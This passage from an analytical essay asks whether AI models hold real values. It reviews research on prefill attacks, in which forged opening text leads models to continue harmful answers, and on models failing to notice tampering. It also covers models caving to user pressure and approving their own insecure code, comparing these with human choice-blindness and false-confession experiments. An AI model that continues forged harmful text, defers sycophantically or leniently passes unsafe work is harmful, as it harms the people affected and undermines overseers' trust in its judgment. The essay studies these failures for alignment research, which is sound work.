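All of these detection rates come from asking models about tampering. Wang and colleagues also replaced single assistant messages in ordinary conversations and then simply asked 14 models to continue. The models almost never remarked on the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. Yet when asked directly, several of the models could tell replaced messages from originals at rates well above chance.

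Cetoli (2026) used a cruder intervention in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replacing every "the" that 19 open-weight models wrote while answering simple factual questions with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe". Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of the replies included a comment that a word was out of place. Fewer than one in a thousand included a comment that a word had been substituted.

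When models did explain the odd word, they usually gave an innocent cause, such as an attempt to be playful, a slip of their own, or a typo in the user's question. The swaps may have made it harder for models to report the problem accurately, because they also garbled the models' comments on it.

After the swaps, all 19 models became less certain about their own next words. Cetoli takes this to mean that every model registered the interference internally. But any text predictor becomes less certain after a nonsensical word, whoever wrote it, so the change doesn't show that the models registered the interference.

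The highest detection rate for dangerous conduct also calls for caution, because the experiment had no control condition. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 histories in which the assistant had already behaved in seriously misaligned ways, let it continue, and then asked whether the earlier messages were its own. For 88% of the histories, it said they were not. But it is hard to get Claude to produce such misconduct itself, so the researchers had no genuine examples with which to measure how often it would wrongly disown its own behavior.

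Claude's denial may therefore have meant only that it wouldn't do such things. When the researchers showed its successor, Opus 4.6, transcripts of programming work, it denied producing nearly all of them, including most of the successful ones it had produced, which shows how little a denial can mean. Denials are hard to interpret for the same reason in studies that test whether a model will continue sabotage already under way.

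### What mistaken ownership can excuse

These results complicate the unfair-test reply, which depends partly on whether the model can tell that the opening is forged. If it can't, its situation is closer to that of people whom experimenters have misled about their own choices, and it may also judge the text more leniently because it takes the text for its own. If it can tell and continues anyway, a defender of its values can't appeal to that mistake and needs a different excuse, such as the model's lack of practice at abandoning a bad start.

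The 28% of forged openings that Claude flagged but followed look like the second case. However, the researchers asked about tampering only after Claude had finished, and the haggis experiment suggests that a model may not make the comparison until someone asks. Claude may have been able to tell that the words were not its own without noticing at the time. There is also nothing wrong with finishing someone else's paragraph in praise of blockbuster games.

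A better test would tell the model beforehand that someone else may have written part of its reply. Wang and colleagues did this with their preference questions, and Claude Opus 4.5's resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where the forged text was. This supports the unfair-test reply, because correcting the model's assumption about authorship changed what it did. But the warning also told Claude to refuse to be steered by words that weren't its own, so Claude may have resisted more partly because it was following that instruction. Researchers could test the effect of knowing the authorship separately by stating who wrote the opening without saying what to do about it. They could also use harmful requests instead of harmless preferences.

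The dilemma also leaves out cases in which a model resists the forged text without noticing that it is forged. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with 331 questions on more serious topics, including everyday ethics and whether Claude would endorse statements about seeking power or deceiving people. With forged reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5's resistance rose to 86.8%, while its detection accuracy fell to 52.7%, barely better than guessing. Claude almost never disowned the forged text in its continuations. When it objected openly, it blamed a leading question or described the forged text as its own overthinking.

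Claude wrongly believed that it had made the mistake, but corrected it anyway. This weakens the claim that models continue prefilled text because they believe they wrote it. This kind of resistance looks like the effect of a stable preference, since it grows with the strength of the preference and doesn't depend on the model noticing that the words are not its own. Someone who thinks alignment is only a mask can answer that a well-established role would produce the same correction.

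Correcting a forged moral judgment may also be easier than abandoning a set of dangerous instructions, because a model can reverse a judgment in one sentence but has to stop partway through the instructions.

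## How people respond to choices they never made

The unfair-test reply compares a prefilled model with a person who trusts a falsified diary. Psychologists have put people in a similar position by secretly swapping what they chose for something else and asking them to explain their choice. Many people defend the choice they never made. Those who think a model's values are real argue that we shouldn't judge the model more harshly for doing the same.

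### Swapped faces and reversed opinions

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to pass over the rejected photograph instead.

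Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time and no more than 26% in total, counting those they identified in an interview afterwards. They noticed somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

Raters found the reasons people gave for swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for real ones. Some reasons could only have come from the wrong photograph, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman cited dark hair as the reason. Others could only have come from the original choice, as when someone shown a solemn face praised its smile. In those cases, the participant had evidently kept some trace of the first preference without noticing the swap.

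Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a trick. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most people would catch the swaps if told to look for them. Similarly, several models could pick out replaced messages when asked but almost never mentioned them otherwise.

Because attractiveness is a matter of taste, the researchers next tested moral opinions. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Half rated general principles, and the others rated statements about issues then in the news, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

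The first page of the survey had a slip of paper lightly glued over some of the statements. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered reversed versions of those statements. "Forbidden" now read "permitted", but the ratings stayed the same. The experimenter then asked participants to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explain their ratings.

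Participants immediately corrected about a third of the reversed principles and almost half of the reversed issues, but 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know which statements had changed judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally against their own original opinion at least once. The opinions were fairly strong, since an undetected reversal moved a person's answer by 4.4 points on average.

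Almost nobody suspected a trick. People who went back to their original opinion assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Claude Opus 4.5 likewise attributed the error to its own overthinking when it corrected forged moral reasoning.

### How much the material matters

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with the kind of judgment developers use to train assistants. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. After four of each worker's comparisons, Wu presented the rejected reply on the next page as the one the worker had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. Workers objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

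One worker had chosen a reply that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

Workers may have noticed some of the 91% of swaps that passed without objection. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the worker wrote that the reply shown was not the one they had picked, but 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them described the manipulation in a final questionnaire but had not objected during the task. Some may have noticed and not thought it worth raising in a paid online task. The workers' preferences were probably weak too, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

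People notice altered responses more often with other material. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61% of the 161 questionnaire answers that the researchers had altered, but 72% of participants missed at least one.

| Study | What people had judged | Swaps noticed or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | Pairs of AI replies | 9% |
| Johansson and colleagues | Pairs of faces | 13% at the time |
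| Hall and colleagues | Moral principles | 34% at the time |
| Hall and colleagues | Current moral issues | 49% at the time |
| *Self-delivered misinformation* | Questionnaire statements | 61% |

The procedures differ too much for an exact ranking, but Hall and colleagues also found within a single study that the more strongly people agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more often they caught its reversal. Even so, people missed 31.4% of the reversals of statements they had rated 1 or 9.

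The link between the strength of an opinion and noticing its reversal is partly built into the method. Reversing a rating of 9 produces a 1, while reversing a 6 produces only a 4, and the bigger change may be easier to notice. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

### Taking the blame for an accident

A prefill is less like a swapped choice, which misleads people about what they preferred, than like experiments that mislead people about what they did. Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, gave students a typing task and warned them not to touch the ALT key. The computer then crashed by design, and the experimenter accused them of pressing the key. All of the students were innocent and at first denied it.

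*Individual differences and false confessions* (Horselenberg, Merckelbach and Josephs, 2003) describes the rest of the procedure. The experimenter asked each of the 75 students to sign a confession. For some of them, another person in the room claimed to have seen them hit the key. Outside the room, a stranger who was secretly part of the experiment asked the student what had happened, and the researchers noted whether the student expressed guilt.

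| Typing pace | Witness | Signed | Expressed guilt to the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | No | 35% | 0% |
| Fast | No | 65% | 12% |
| Slow | Yes | 89% | 44% |
| Fast | Yes | 100% | 65% |

The false evidence most affected students who had been typing too fast to be sure which keys they had hit. Many of those who signed the confession when no witness had accused them apparently didn't believe it and only wanted the matter over with.

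Horselenberg and colleagues objected that confessing had no consequences for the students. In their own version, which used the SHIFT key, students who signed a confession would lose 80% of their participation fee, and the experimenter herself claimed to have seen them press the key. Of 34 students, 27 signed anyway, 14 said they were fully responsible, and 19 gave details of how it had happened. The researchers had asked what could have happened, which may have encouraged students to invent details.

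These results support the claim that people can accept a forged record of their own conduct. But the students who expressed guilt still cared about not ruining someone's data, and they applied that value to a false belief about the past. A prefilled model that did the same would take responsibility for the harmful opening and try to make up for it. A vulnerable model instead adds to the harm, even though accepting that it did something wrong would give it no reason to continue.

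### Learning what one thinks from what one does

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from the 1960s, offers one explanation of why a forged record has such influence. According to Bem, people often work out their attitudes as an outside observer would, from their own behavior and its circumstances, especially when their inner feelings are faint or unclear. Someone asked whether they like jazz may think of how often they put it on. If a person's record of their own behavior is false, the same method will give them a false attitude.

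Ortega and his co-authors warned against this inference in artificial systems. If Bem is right, people make it routinely, usually without harm, because the behavior they look back on is nearly always their own.

Researchers have long studied how behavior affects attitudes through induced compliance, in which they get people to argue for something they oppose and then measure whether their opinions have changed. These studies typically found that opinions changed more when people felt free to refuse. Cognitive dissonance theory attributes the difference to the discomfort of freely contradicting oneself. Self-perception theory can also explain it, since an observer learns little about someone's beliefs from an essay they had to write.

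*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested the finding with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories. It adapted a 1983 experiment that had used ten students per group. In most laboratories, two groups had to list arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees, supposedly for a committee that was about to decide. The experimenter reminded one of these groups that they were free to decline and simply told the other to begin. A third group wrote about a neutral topic.

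On a nine-point scale, support for the policy rose by 1.00 point among students who had chosen to write in its favor and by 0.97 among those assigned to do so, compared with 0.47 in the neutral group. Arguing for the policy therefore shifted opinions a little, but whether students had chosen to do it made no detectable difference.

The assigned students rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 out of 9, compared with 6.50 in the group that had a choice, so a defender of the old finding can point out that they didn't feel very constrained. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accept in *When Replication Fails* that this justifies some skepticism and that their result doesn't refute dissonance theory. But they also found nine earlier studies that were still reported as support for the theory, although their assigned groups had felt even freer.

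The equal shifts are also hard to explain with self-perception theory, for the reason just given about essays written to order. Vaidis and colleagues doubt the theory for another reason. Students who argued for the policy reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the neutral group, and self-perception involves neither. But among students who chose to write, those who felt more discomfort ended up less favorable to the policy, so discomfort doesn't seem to have caused the shift. The students may have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments.

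Whatever the cause, the effect was small. The students who had chosen to argue for higher fees still firmly opposed them afterward, rating the idea 2.60 out of 9. They also knew that they were writing on request, so the experiment shows how real conduct affects an attitude, not how forged conduct does. In the group reminded that they could decline, 11% either refused or didn't write the essay as asked, for example by slipping in an argument for their own side, compared with 6% of the assigned group.

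### The reductio

Those who defend a model's values can use the human experiments to argue by reductio ad absurdum, which means showing that a claim leads to something nobody would accept:

1. Suppose that going along with one's own forged conduct shows that one lacks the value it violates.
2. Many ordinary people go along with forged conduct, and even argue for moral positions that they rejected minutes earlier.
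3. So these people lack the values in question.
4. That is absurd, so the supposition is false.

Hall and colleagues considered a similar argument about their own participants, that an opinion isn't real if the person holding it will endorse the opposite a moment later. This would imply that about half of the Swedish population has no articulate attitude to the most prominent moral issues of the day, which Hall and colleagues call "a most uninviting conclusion".

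The argument does refute the claim that deferring to forged conduct always shows a lack of values. It doesn't show that deference is no evidence at all, and the mask view needs only the weaker claim. Some invented numbers bring out the difference. Suppose that 30% of those who hold a value accept a reversal of it, compared with 60% of those who don't hold it. If we were already 95% sure that a person held the value, seeing them accept the reversal should lower our confidence only to about 90%:

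(0.95 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.6) ≈ 0.90

Someone undecided about a model might start at 50%, and the same behavior would lower that to 33%. We excuse people partly because we know much else about them, such as how they treat their friends and what they have given up for their principles. A mask theorist can fairly ask for comparable evidence about the model.

The third line is also less absurd than it can sound. Someone who defends an answer they never gave on email surveillance might have no settled view on that policy but still care a great deal about honesty and cruelty. Even if this is true of many survey answers, it doesn't mean that the participants have no values.

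### Where the comparison runs out

In the moral survey, people resisted more when their opinions were stronger. Someone who believes alignment is only a mask could use this finding in reply. A refusal to help with a mass poisoning ought to be far firmer than a preference between two faces. If people give way more when their opinions are weaker, then a model that gives way on the gravest requests looks weakly committed at best.

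People in these experiments also rarely had to do anything after explaining a choice or signing a form. There is some evidence of longer effects. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people have shown an increased preference for the swapped-in option immediately afterwards. Wu cites earlier work in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. A changed voting intention matters more than a changed taste in faces, but it is still very different from finishing instructions for a poison.

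None of these experiments tested whether people will continue a serious harm because someone has convinced them they already started it. The tuition essays came closest to a harmful act, since the students believed their arguments might help raise everyone's fees. But the students had been asked to write the essays, and higher fees are a mild harm. A direct test would be hard to run ethically, because the researcher would have to persuade someone that they were halfway through hurting another person.

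Most of us would expect a decent person who found themselves partway through a harmful answer to stop, whoever they thought had started it. The harm would be in front of them, whereas people handed the wrong photograph in a choice-blindness experiment have nothing repellent in front of them. Models that continue a harmful prefill usually still detect the harm too, so they differ from someone who has merely lost track of which face they picked.

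In another respect, the comparison is unfair to models. The people in the park accepted the forged answers even though they remembered filling in the survey a few minutes earlier and many had held their opinions for years. Beyond its trained dispositions, a model has at most a trace of what it was about to say, and it has had far less practice than people at changing its mind mid-sentence.

### The situationist reply

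A mask theorist can also accept the conclusion that the reductio treats as absurd. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris have used experiments in social psychology to argue that human behavior depends much more on circumstances than our talk of character suggests. In one often-cited experiment, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway, and those who had been told they were late were much less likely to stop and help. On this view, people's kindness and honesty are less robust than we like to think, so it is no surprise that a doctored survey can reverse an opinion.

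Harman questioned whether character traits in the ordinary sense exist at all. Doris allowed for narrower ones, such as being reliably honest with friends but not about taxes. Doris's view fits the evidence on models quite well. An assistant could have a dependable disposition to refuse when it starts its own reply and a much weaker one when someone else has started it.

Situationism weakens the reductio, but it also weakens the mask view. If circumstances elicit people's conduct in much the same way that context elicits an assistant's, then dependence on context doesn't distinguish the assistant from people, and "mask" describes character in general. To keep the contrast, the mask theorist has to say that models depend on context much more than people do. That may well be true, since a few words can turn many models from near-certain refusal to compliance, but it is a claim about degree,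 and nobody can establish it by comparing models that continue instructions for a weapon with people who defend the wrong photograph.

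## How language models treat answers shown as their own

People in the choice-blindness experiments defended a choice because they thought they had made it. A model might likewise continue a prefill because it takes the text to be its own, or it might continue the text only because it is there, as a base model does. The comparison with people holds only if the first explanation is at least partly true. If the model would continue the text just as readily whoever seemed to have written it, then being misled about its own conduct can't be why it continues.

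Most relevant experiments use questions with a right answer, such as arithmetic or geography, because researchers can then easily tell when a model has stuck with an answer it can otherwise identify as wrong.

### Mistakes a model knows are mistakes

Zhang, Press and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether 9677 is a prime number. The models answered yes or no in their first word more than 95% of the time, often wrongly, and then made up support for the answer. GPT-4 said that 9677 wasn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, but when asked separately, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor. In a new conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false supporting claims, and GPT-4 87%.

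These models had made the first mistake themselves, so the experiment can't distinguish attachment to one's own answer from a habit of writing coherent text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, came closer by planting the same error in two places. In one version the error stood in the model's own turn and the model continued from there, which makes it a prefill with a wrong sum in place of a crime. In the other, the user's message contained the error and the model replied to it. Tsui's measure compares how often the model still reached the right answer:

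blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

The blind spot is the percentage by which a model's accuracy falls when an error is shown as its own instead of the user's. A model that got 80% right after the user's errors and 28% right after its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open-weight models without extended reasoning was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Some of the errors were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, so ignorance can't explain the gap.

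This is weaker evidence that ownership matters than it looks, because when the error is in the user's message, the model also gets to begin a fresh reply. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate the two differences and limits the claim to conversational role, not authorship. Another of Tsui's results suggests that the fresh start explains much of the effect. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, even though the error was still in the model's own turn. The models apparently needed a cue to reconsider more than they needed the error to be presented as someone else's.

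Tsui attributes the blind spot, models' failure to correct their own errors, to training data. In five common post-training datasets, the median example contained no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76.0%, which supports a remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023. Qi and colleagues found that shallow refusal also stems from a shortage of training examples that show recovery.

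Planted errors exaggerate the problem, however. When Tsui took real mistakes that models had failed to correct and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model may often lack the knowledge to correct its real mistakes.

### An answer shown or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, avoided that difficulty by giving the model a fresh turn in every condition. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two figures was the latitude of a city. In a second message, they gave it another model's answer and stated accuracy, then asked for a final answer. The other model was fictitious, and its answer either agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out.

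In half of the conditions, the model could see its own first answer. In the rest, the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they would remember their first answers.

| Task | How the first answer appeared | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Latitudes | Hidden | 32.5% |
| Latitudes | Shown as the model's own | 13.1% |
| Latitudes | Hidden, said to be another model's | 31.3% |
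| Latitudes | Shown, said to be another model's | 33.2% |
| Even numbers | Real answer, shown as its own | 8.8% |
| Even numbers | Wrong answer, shown as its own | 74.5% |

Showing Gemma its own answer made it much less likely to change that answer and raised its confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, though this gave it no new information. The effect disappeared when the answer seemed to come from another model.

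That contrast is the reverse of what good reasoning would produce. A model's earlier answer comes from the same knowledge it is about to use again, so seeing it should change nothing. Another model's answer is a second opinion. If two models are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, then their agreement should raise confidence to 90%:

(0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.90

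Gemma ignored answers credited to another model but deferred to answers shown as its own. This is the best evidence that ownership itself has an effect, but the message that credited the answer to another model also said that model's accuracy was unknown. Gemma got no such warning about its own answer, so some of the difference may come from the warning.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma favored its visible answer only because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the network. They gave it a list of 400 invented cities with their latitudes, so the prompt contained all the information required to answer. Gemma still changed hidden answers more often than visible ones (33.2% versus 17.2%).

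The last row of the table is the study's nearest equivalent to a prefill. The researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, which it always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong number. Gemma usually abandoned the forged answer, so it must have processed the question again instead of copying. It kept the wrong number in about a quarter of trials, averaged across every kind of advice.

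The transcript in Tsui's experiment also presented a plain mistake as the model's own, but the models often left it uncorrected. Gemma received a new message inviting a final answer, whereas Tsui's models had to correct themselves in the middle of a reply. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that having a natural place to stop matters more than whose mistake it seems to be. With harmful text, Claude Sonnet 4 similarly refused far more often once it had an extra turn.

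Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones. But when the adviser disagreed, GPT-4o still changed 83.8% of its visible answers, compared with 87.9% of its hidden ones. When its answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B gave opposing advice about 2.6 times the weight that Bayes' rule would. Unless its confidence was above about 0.77, it usually changed its answer even when the adviser was described as right half the time, no better than chance.

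### Telling a model what it chose

A prefill inserts text the model didn't write into its side of the conversation without commenting on it, whereas Wu, in the part of the study that used AI judges, left the models' answers intact and misdescribed them. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of AI replies and explained their choices. In the next message, Wu calmly congratulated the model on preferring the reply it had rejected and asked what made that reply stronger.

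Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In one pilot example, DeepSeek-V3 first dismissed a reply as unhelpful and repetitive, but praised it as focused and clear after being told that it had preferred that reply.

Most of the models did far better than the human workers in Wu's study, but the models could see their own earlier words. Wu therefore repeated the test with only the letter of the chosen reply on record, without the reasons. Acceptance of the false claim rose significantly in four models, most in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one model, and six still rejected the claim almost every time. The letter alone was enough to show that the claim was false, so the four models that did worse had probably been relying on the mismatch between their stated reasons and the user's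 claim. A prefill gives a model even less evidence, because the reply contains none of the model's own reasons that might contradict the forged opening.

Wu also reports that models gave up weak preferences more readily than strong ones. However, the study counted a preference as strong if it matched the human annotators' choice, which is only an indirect measure of strength.

Open pressure had a much larger effect than misattribution. In this test, the user described the model's choice correctly, said the other reply was much better, and suggested that the model reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. (Wu left out the other two because a coding error had mixed the pressure with a false attribution.) Some of this may be reasonable, since many of the pairs were close and a user's taste is relevant. But the models switched even though the user had described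 their choices correctly, and a drive to stay true to past choices can't be very strong if a user's mild disagreement overrides it.

Models can also defer more to a source than to a person. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note to trivia questions that attributed a particular wrong answer to a verified source. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers the model had got right without it. The same wrong answer from a user claiming to be an expert had less effect in most of the models. A note in the same format that endorsed no answer changed at most 2.9% of answers in the open-weight models.

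How a model responds to an answer in the text therefore depends on who seems to endorse it, and models process some attributions through partly separate internal mechanisms. When Kumar and Chopra removed the pattern of activity linked to sources from Qwen3.5, compliance with wrong sources fell by 69.6 percentage points and compliance with wrong users fell by 16.8. Removing the pattern linked to users had a larger effect on compliance with wrong users than with wrong sources. They didn't test how much a model defers to answers shown as its own, but their results suggest that ownership is one kind of endorsement among several, and not obviously the strongest.

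### Leniency towards real and forged actions

AI companies increasingly have models check their own work, such as code the models have just written. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rate an action as safer and more correct when it appears in their own earlier turn than when a user presents the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the code appeared in its own earlier turn. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias.

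Models were generally more lenient toward their own work in a previous turn than toward someone else's work placed there, so position in the transcript was not all that mattered. In a new conversation, GPT-5 rated its own working code above its own failing code 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the code was in its previous turn. But when Khullar and colleagues put GPT-5's code in Claude Sonnet 4's previous turn, Claude rated the working code higher 99% of the time. Telling a model that it had written something, without placing the text in its turn, had little effect on its ratings. Average ratings of insecure code typically moved by less than half a point out of ten.

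The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action, so the model must have had some clue to authorship besides the label. This counts against the claim that forged text affects a model as real commitment does. The researchers suggest that models recognize their own output in some way. Familiar style is a plausible clue, since it also determines whether models call a text their own when asked. If so, a model would be less lenient toward a harmful opening that an attacker wrote in another style than toward one it had written itself.

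Even so, ownership could matter later in the reply. A prefill may be only a few words long, so by the time the model has added a paragraph of harmful instructions, it has written most of the reply itself. Any leniency towards its own work could then help to keep it going. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Models also gave mixed results when shown harmful conduct falsely presented as their own. In a set of risky computer-use scenarios, some models rated actions as less dangerous when the actions appeared to be their own. For essays about ethical dilemmas, none written by the models, Khullar and colleagues describe leniency as the more common shift. But in their ranking by average change, three of ten models became more lenient and seven became harsher. We can't predict from these results whether a model would excuse a harmful opening that it took for its own or judge it more severely.

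### Essays about Putin

Psychologists have also tested whether arguing for a position changes what a model later asserts. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted the induced-compliance experiment for GPT-4o, asking it to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then to rate him as a leader. They told it to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge, but its ratings still moved strongly toward the position it had argued.

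A favorable essay in the conversation might raise later ratings simply by making favorable words more likely. To test this, Lehr and colleagues let GPT-4o choose which essay to write in some trials, though they added that one kind would be more useful. Ratings after favorable and unfavorable essays differed by 3.23 standard deviations when the model had no choice and 4.18 when it had one. Differences in the quality of the essays, as rated by Claude 3.5, didn't explain the increase. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, but acknowledged that ordinary effects of context may account for part of the shift.

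In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025), Cummins, Elson and Hussey repeated the first of the two experiments, but in some conditions they supplied the essay themselves in the user's message. GPT-4o's ratings shifted toward the essay's position regardless of who had written it. The text alone is therefore enough to move the ratings, as someone who considers the assistant a mask would expect. But this doesn't explain the effect of choice, because the first experiment had no condition without a choice. Cummins and colleagues attribute that effect to models' well-known sensitivity to small changes in wording. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues answered that new data refute the criticism, and that they had never claimed GPT-4o was sentient.

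In the replication by Vaidis and colleagues, students' attitudes shifted by nearly the same amount whether or not they had a choice, so GPT-4o resembled the people described in psychology textbooks more closely than those students did. Its training data presumably included a great deal about cognitive dissonance, and it may have been continuing the conversation as a person in such an experiment is supposed to behave. That would be a kind of role-play, and it would tell us little about whether GPT-4o has a self to be consistent with.

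### From wrong answers to harmful ones

A model probably defers somewhat more to an answer because it is shown as its own, since Gemma treated the same visible answer differently depending on whose it was. But this is unlikely to be the main reason prefills work. Gemma was less likely to keep its answers when it was unsure of them, and it readily changed them when contradicted, whereas a prefill can overturn a refusal that is otherwise almost certain. Kwon's base models also depended on the prefill to keep producing harmful text, even though they have no settled assistant identity to stay consistent with.

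Results about latitudes and sums may not apply to harmful requests. A model can detect a wrong sum by working it out again, but instructions for making a poison may be entirely accurate. Checking their accuracy won't give the model a reason to stop, so it has to treat the harm as one.

An earlier answer can be evidence about a fact. People reasonably trust a sum they did yesterday, for example. But having started a harmful answer is not evidence that finishing it is acceptable, unless the model infers that it must have had a good reason to begin. A model that defers to its own earlier arithmetic may therefore be making a small mistake about evidence, while one that continues a poison recipe is either making a much stranger inference or not weighing evidence at all.

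Safety training, however, might make a model abandon a harmful opening more readily than a wrong number, because developers train models at length to refuse dangerous requests and do nothing comparable for facts such as the latitudes of cities. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted forged reasoning more on serious moral questions than on trivial preferences, but it only had to give a judgment on those questions, not refuse a request.

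A direct test would combine the designs of Tsui and Kumaran. Researchers could place the same harmful answer, cut off mid-sentence, in the model's own turn and vary only whether an earlier message attributed it to the model, to another model or to nobody. If the refusal rate hardly changed, defenders of the model's values could no longer blame the vulnerability on misplaced loyalty to its own past conduct. They could still blame a lack of practice at changing course. Tsui's experiments support that explanation, because models also failed to change course in arithmetic that involved no harm.

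## What would separate a role from lasting values

A model may continue harmful text to stay consistent with words that someone else wrote in its name, or because it was never trained to stop partway through a harmful response. In either case, the failure supports the mask view only to the extent that it is more likely in a model without values than in a model with them.

### How much a failure should change our minds

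Suppose an observer starts out undecided, giving a probability of 50% to the mask view and 50% to the view that the model's values are real. The model then continues a harmful prefill. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the mask view:

P(mask | continues) = P(continues | mask) / [ P(continues | mask) + P(continues | values) ]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the mask view and the real-values view start out equally likely. A model that is only playing a role would continue a harmful prefill 95% of the time, and a model with real values but no training in recovery would continue it 80% of the time. Seeing the model continue would then raise the probability of the mask view from 50% to only about 54% (0.95 / 1.75), so the observer would learn almost nothing. If developers had trained the model to recover from bad starts, and with real values it would continue only 20% of the time,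 the same failure would raise that probability to about 83% (0.95 / 1.15).

The dispute is mainly over how likely a model with real values would be to continue a harmful response after a prefill. People who think the values are real consider this likely, because training gave most models so little practice at stopping partway through a response. Mask theorists think it unlikely, because they expect anyone who cared about the victims to stop even without practice. Nobody can measure the probability directly without a model that both sides agree has real values.

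The 83% also assumes that recovery training has no effect on a mere role, which would still continue the prefill 95% of the time. If the training installs a reflex that works in any network, a role might continue only 25% of the time, and a failure would put the probability of the mask view at 0.25 / 0.45, or about 56%.

By the same arithmetic, a success can be more informative than a failure. If a model without recovery training breaks off the harmful text, the probability of the mask view falls from 50% to 20% (0.05 / 0.25). Outsiders often can't interpret a success, though, because they don't know what the developers trained the model to do.

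If a model would fail a prefill test with probability 0.95 when its alignment is a mask and 0.80 when its values are lasting, ten independent failures would raise the probability of the mask view from 50% to 85%. But if the same lack of practice at recovering from prefills caused all ten failures, the last nine would add very little evidence. An observer would therefore learn more from ten different kinds of test than from a thousand similar prefills.

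### Packed glasses and foam dishes

Under the working definition, a value is a lasting disposition. Philosophers have long argued about when a thing has a disposition it fails to show. On the simplest account, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the standard counterexamples. One is the packed glass mentioned earlier, which would survive a blow yet still seems fragile. Philosophers call the packing a "masker", which is confusing here because this kind of mask covers a disposition that really exists.

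Something can also behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. In one example, a foam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a person who hates foam tears it apart on hearing the sound. The dish breaks whenever anyone strikes it, but it isn't fragile. The small Llama model that resisted every prefill while a second model steered its output was much like the dish.

A third case is a live electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire go dead as soon as a conductor touches it. Packing leaves a disposition in place and blocks its effect, whereas this device removes the disposition. A prefill works like packing if the refusing assistant is still the speaker but can't stop. It works like the device if the network switches to a callous speaker. Either way, the assistant was disposed to refuse until the test began, so showing that prefills change the speaker doesn't show that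 the usual speaker lacked the disposition. Still, a disposition that disappears whenever someone prefills a few words is unlikely to be a lasting one.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject the usual description of the glass. They hold that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, but not simply when struck. The equivalent for an assistant would be a disposition to refuse when it begins its own reply, which is the kind of narrow trait Doris allows for.

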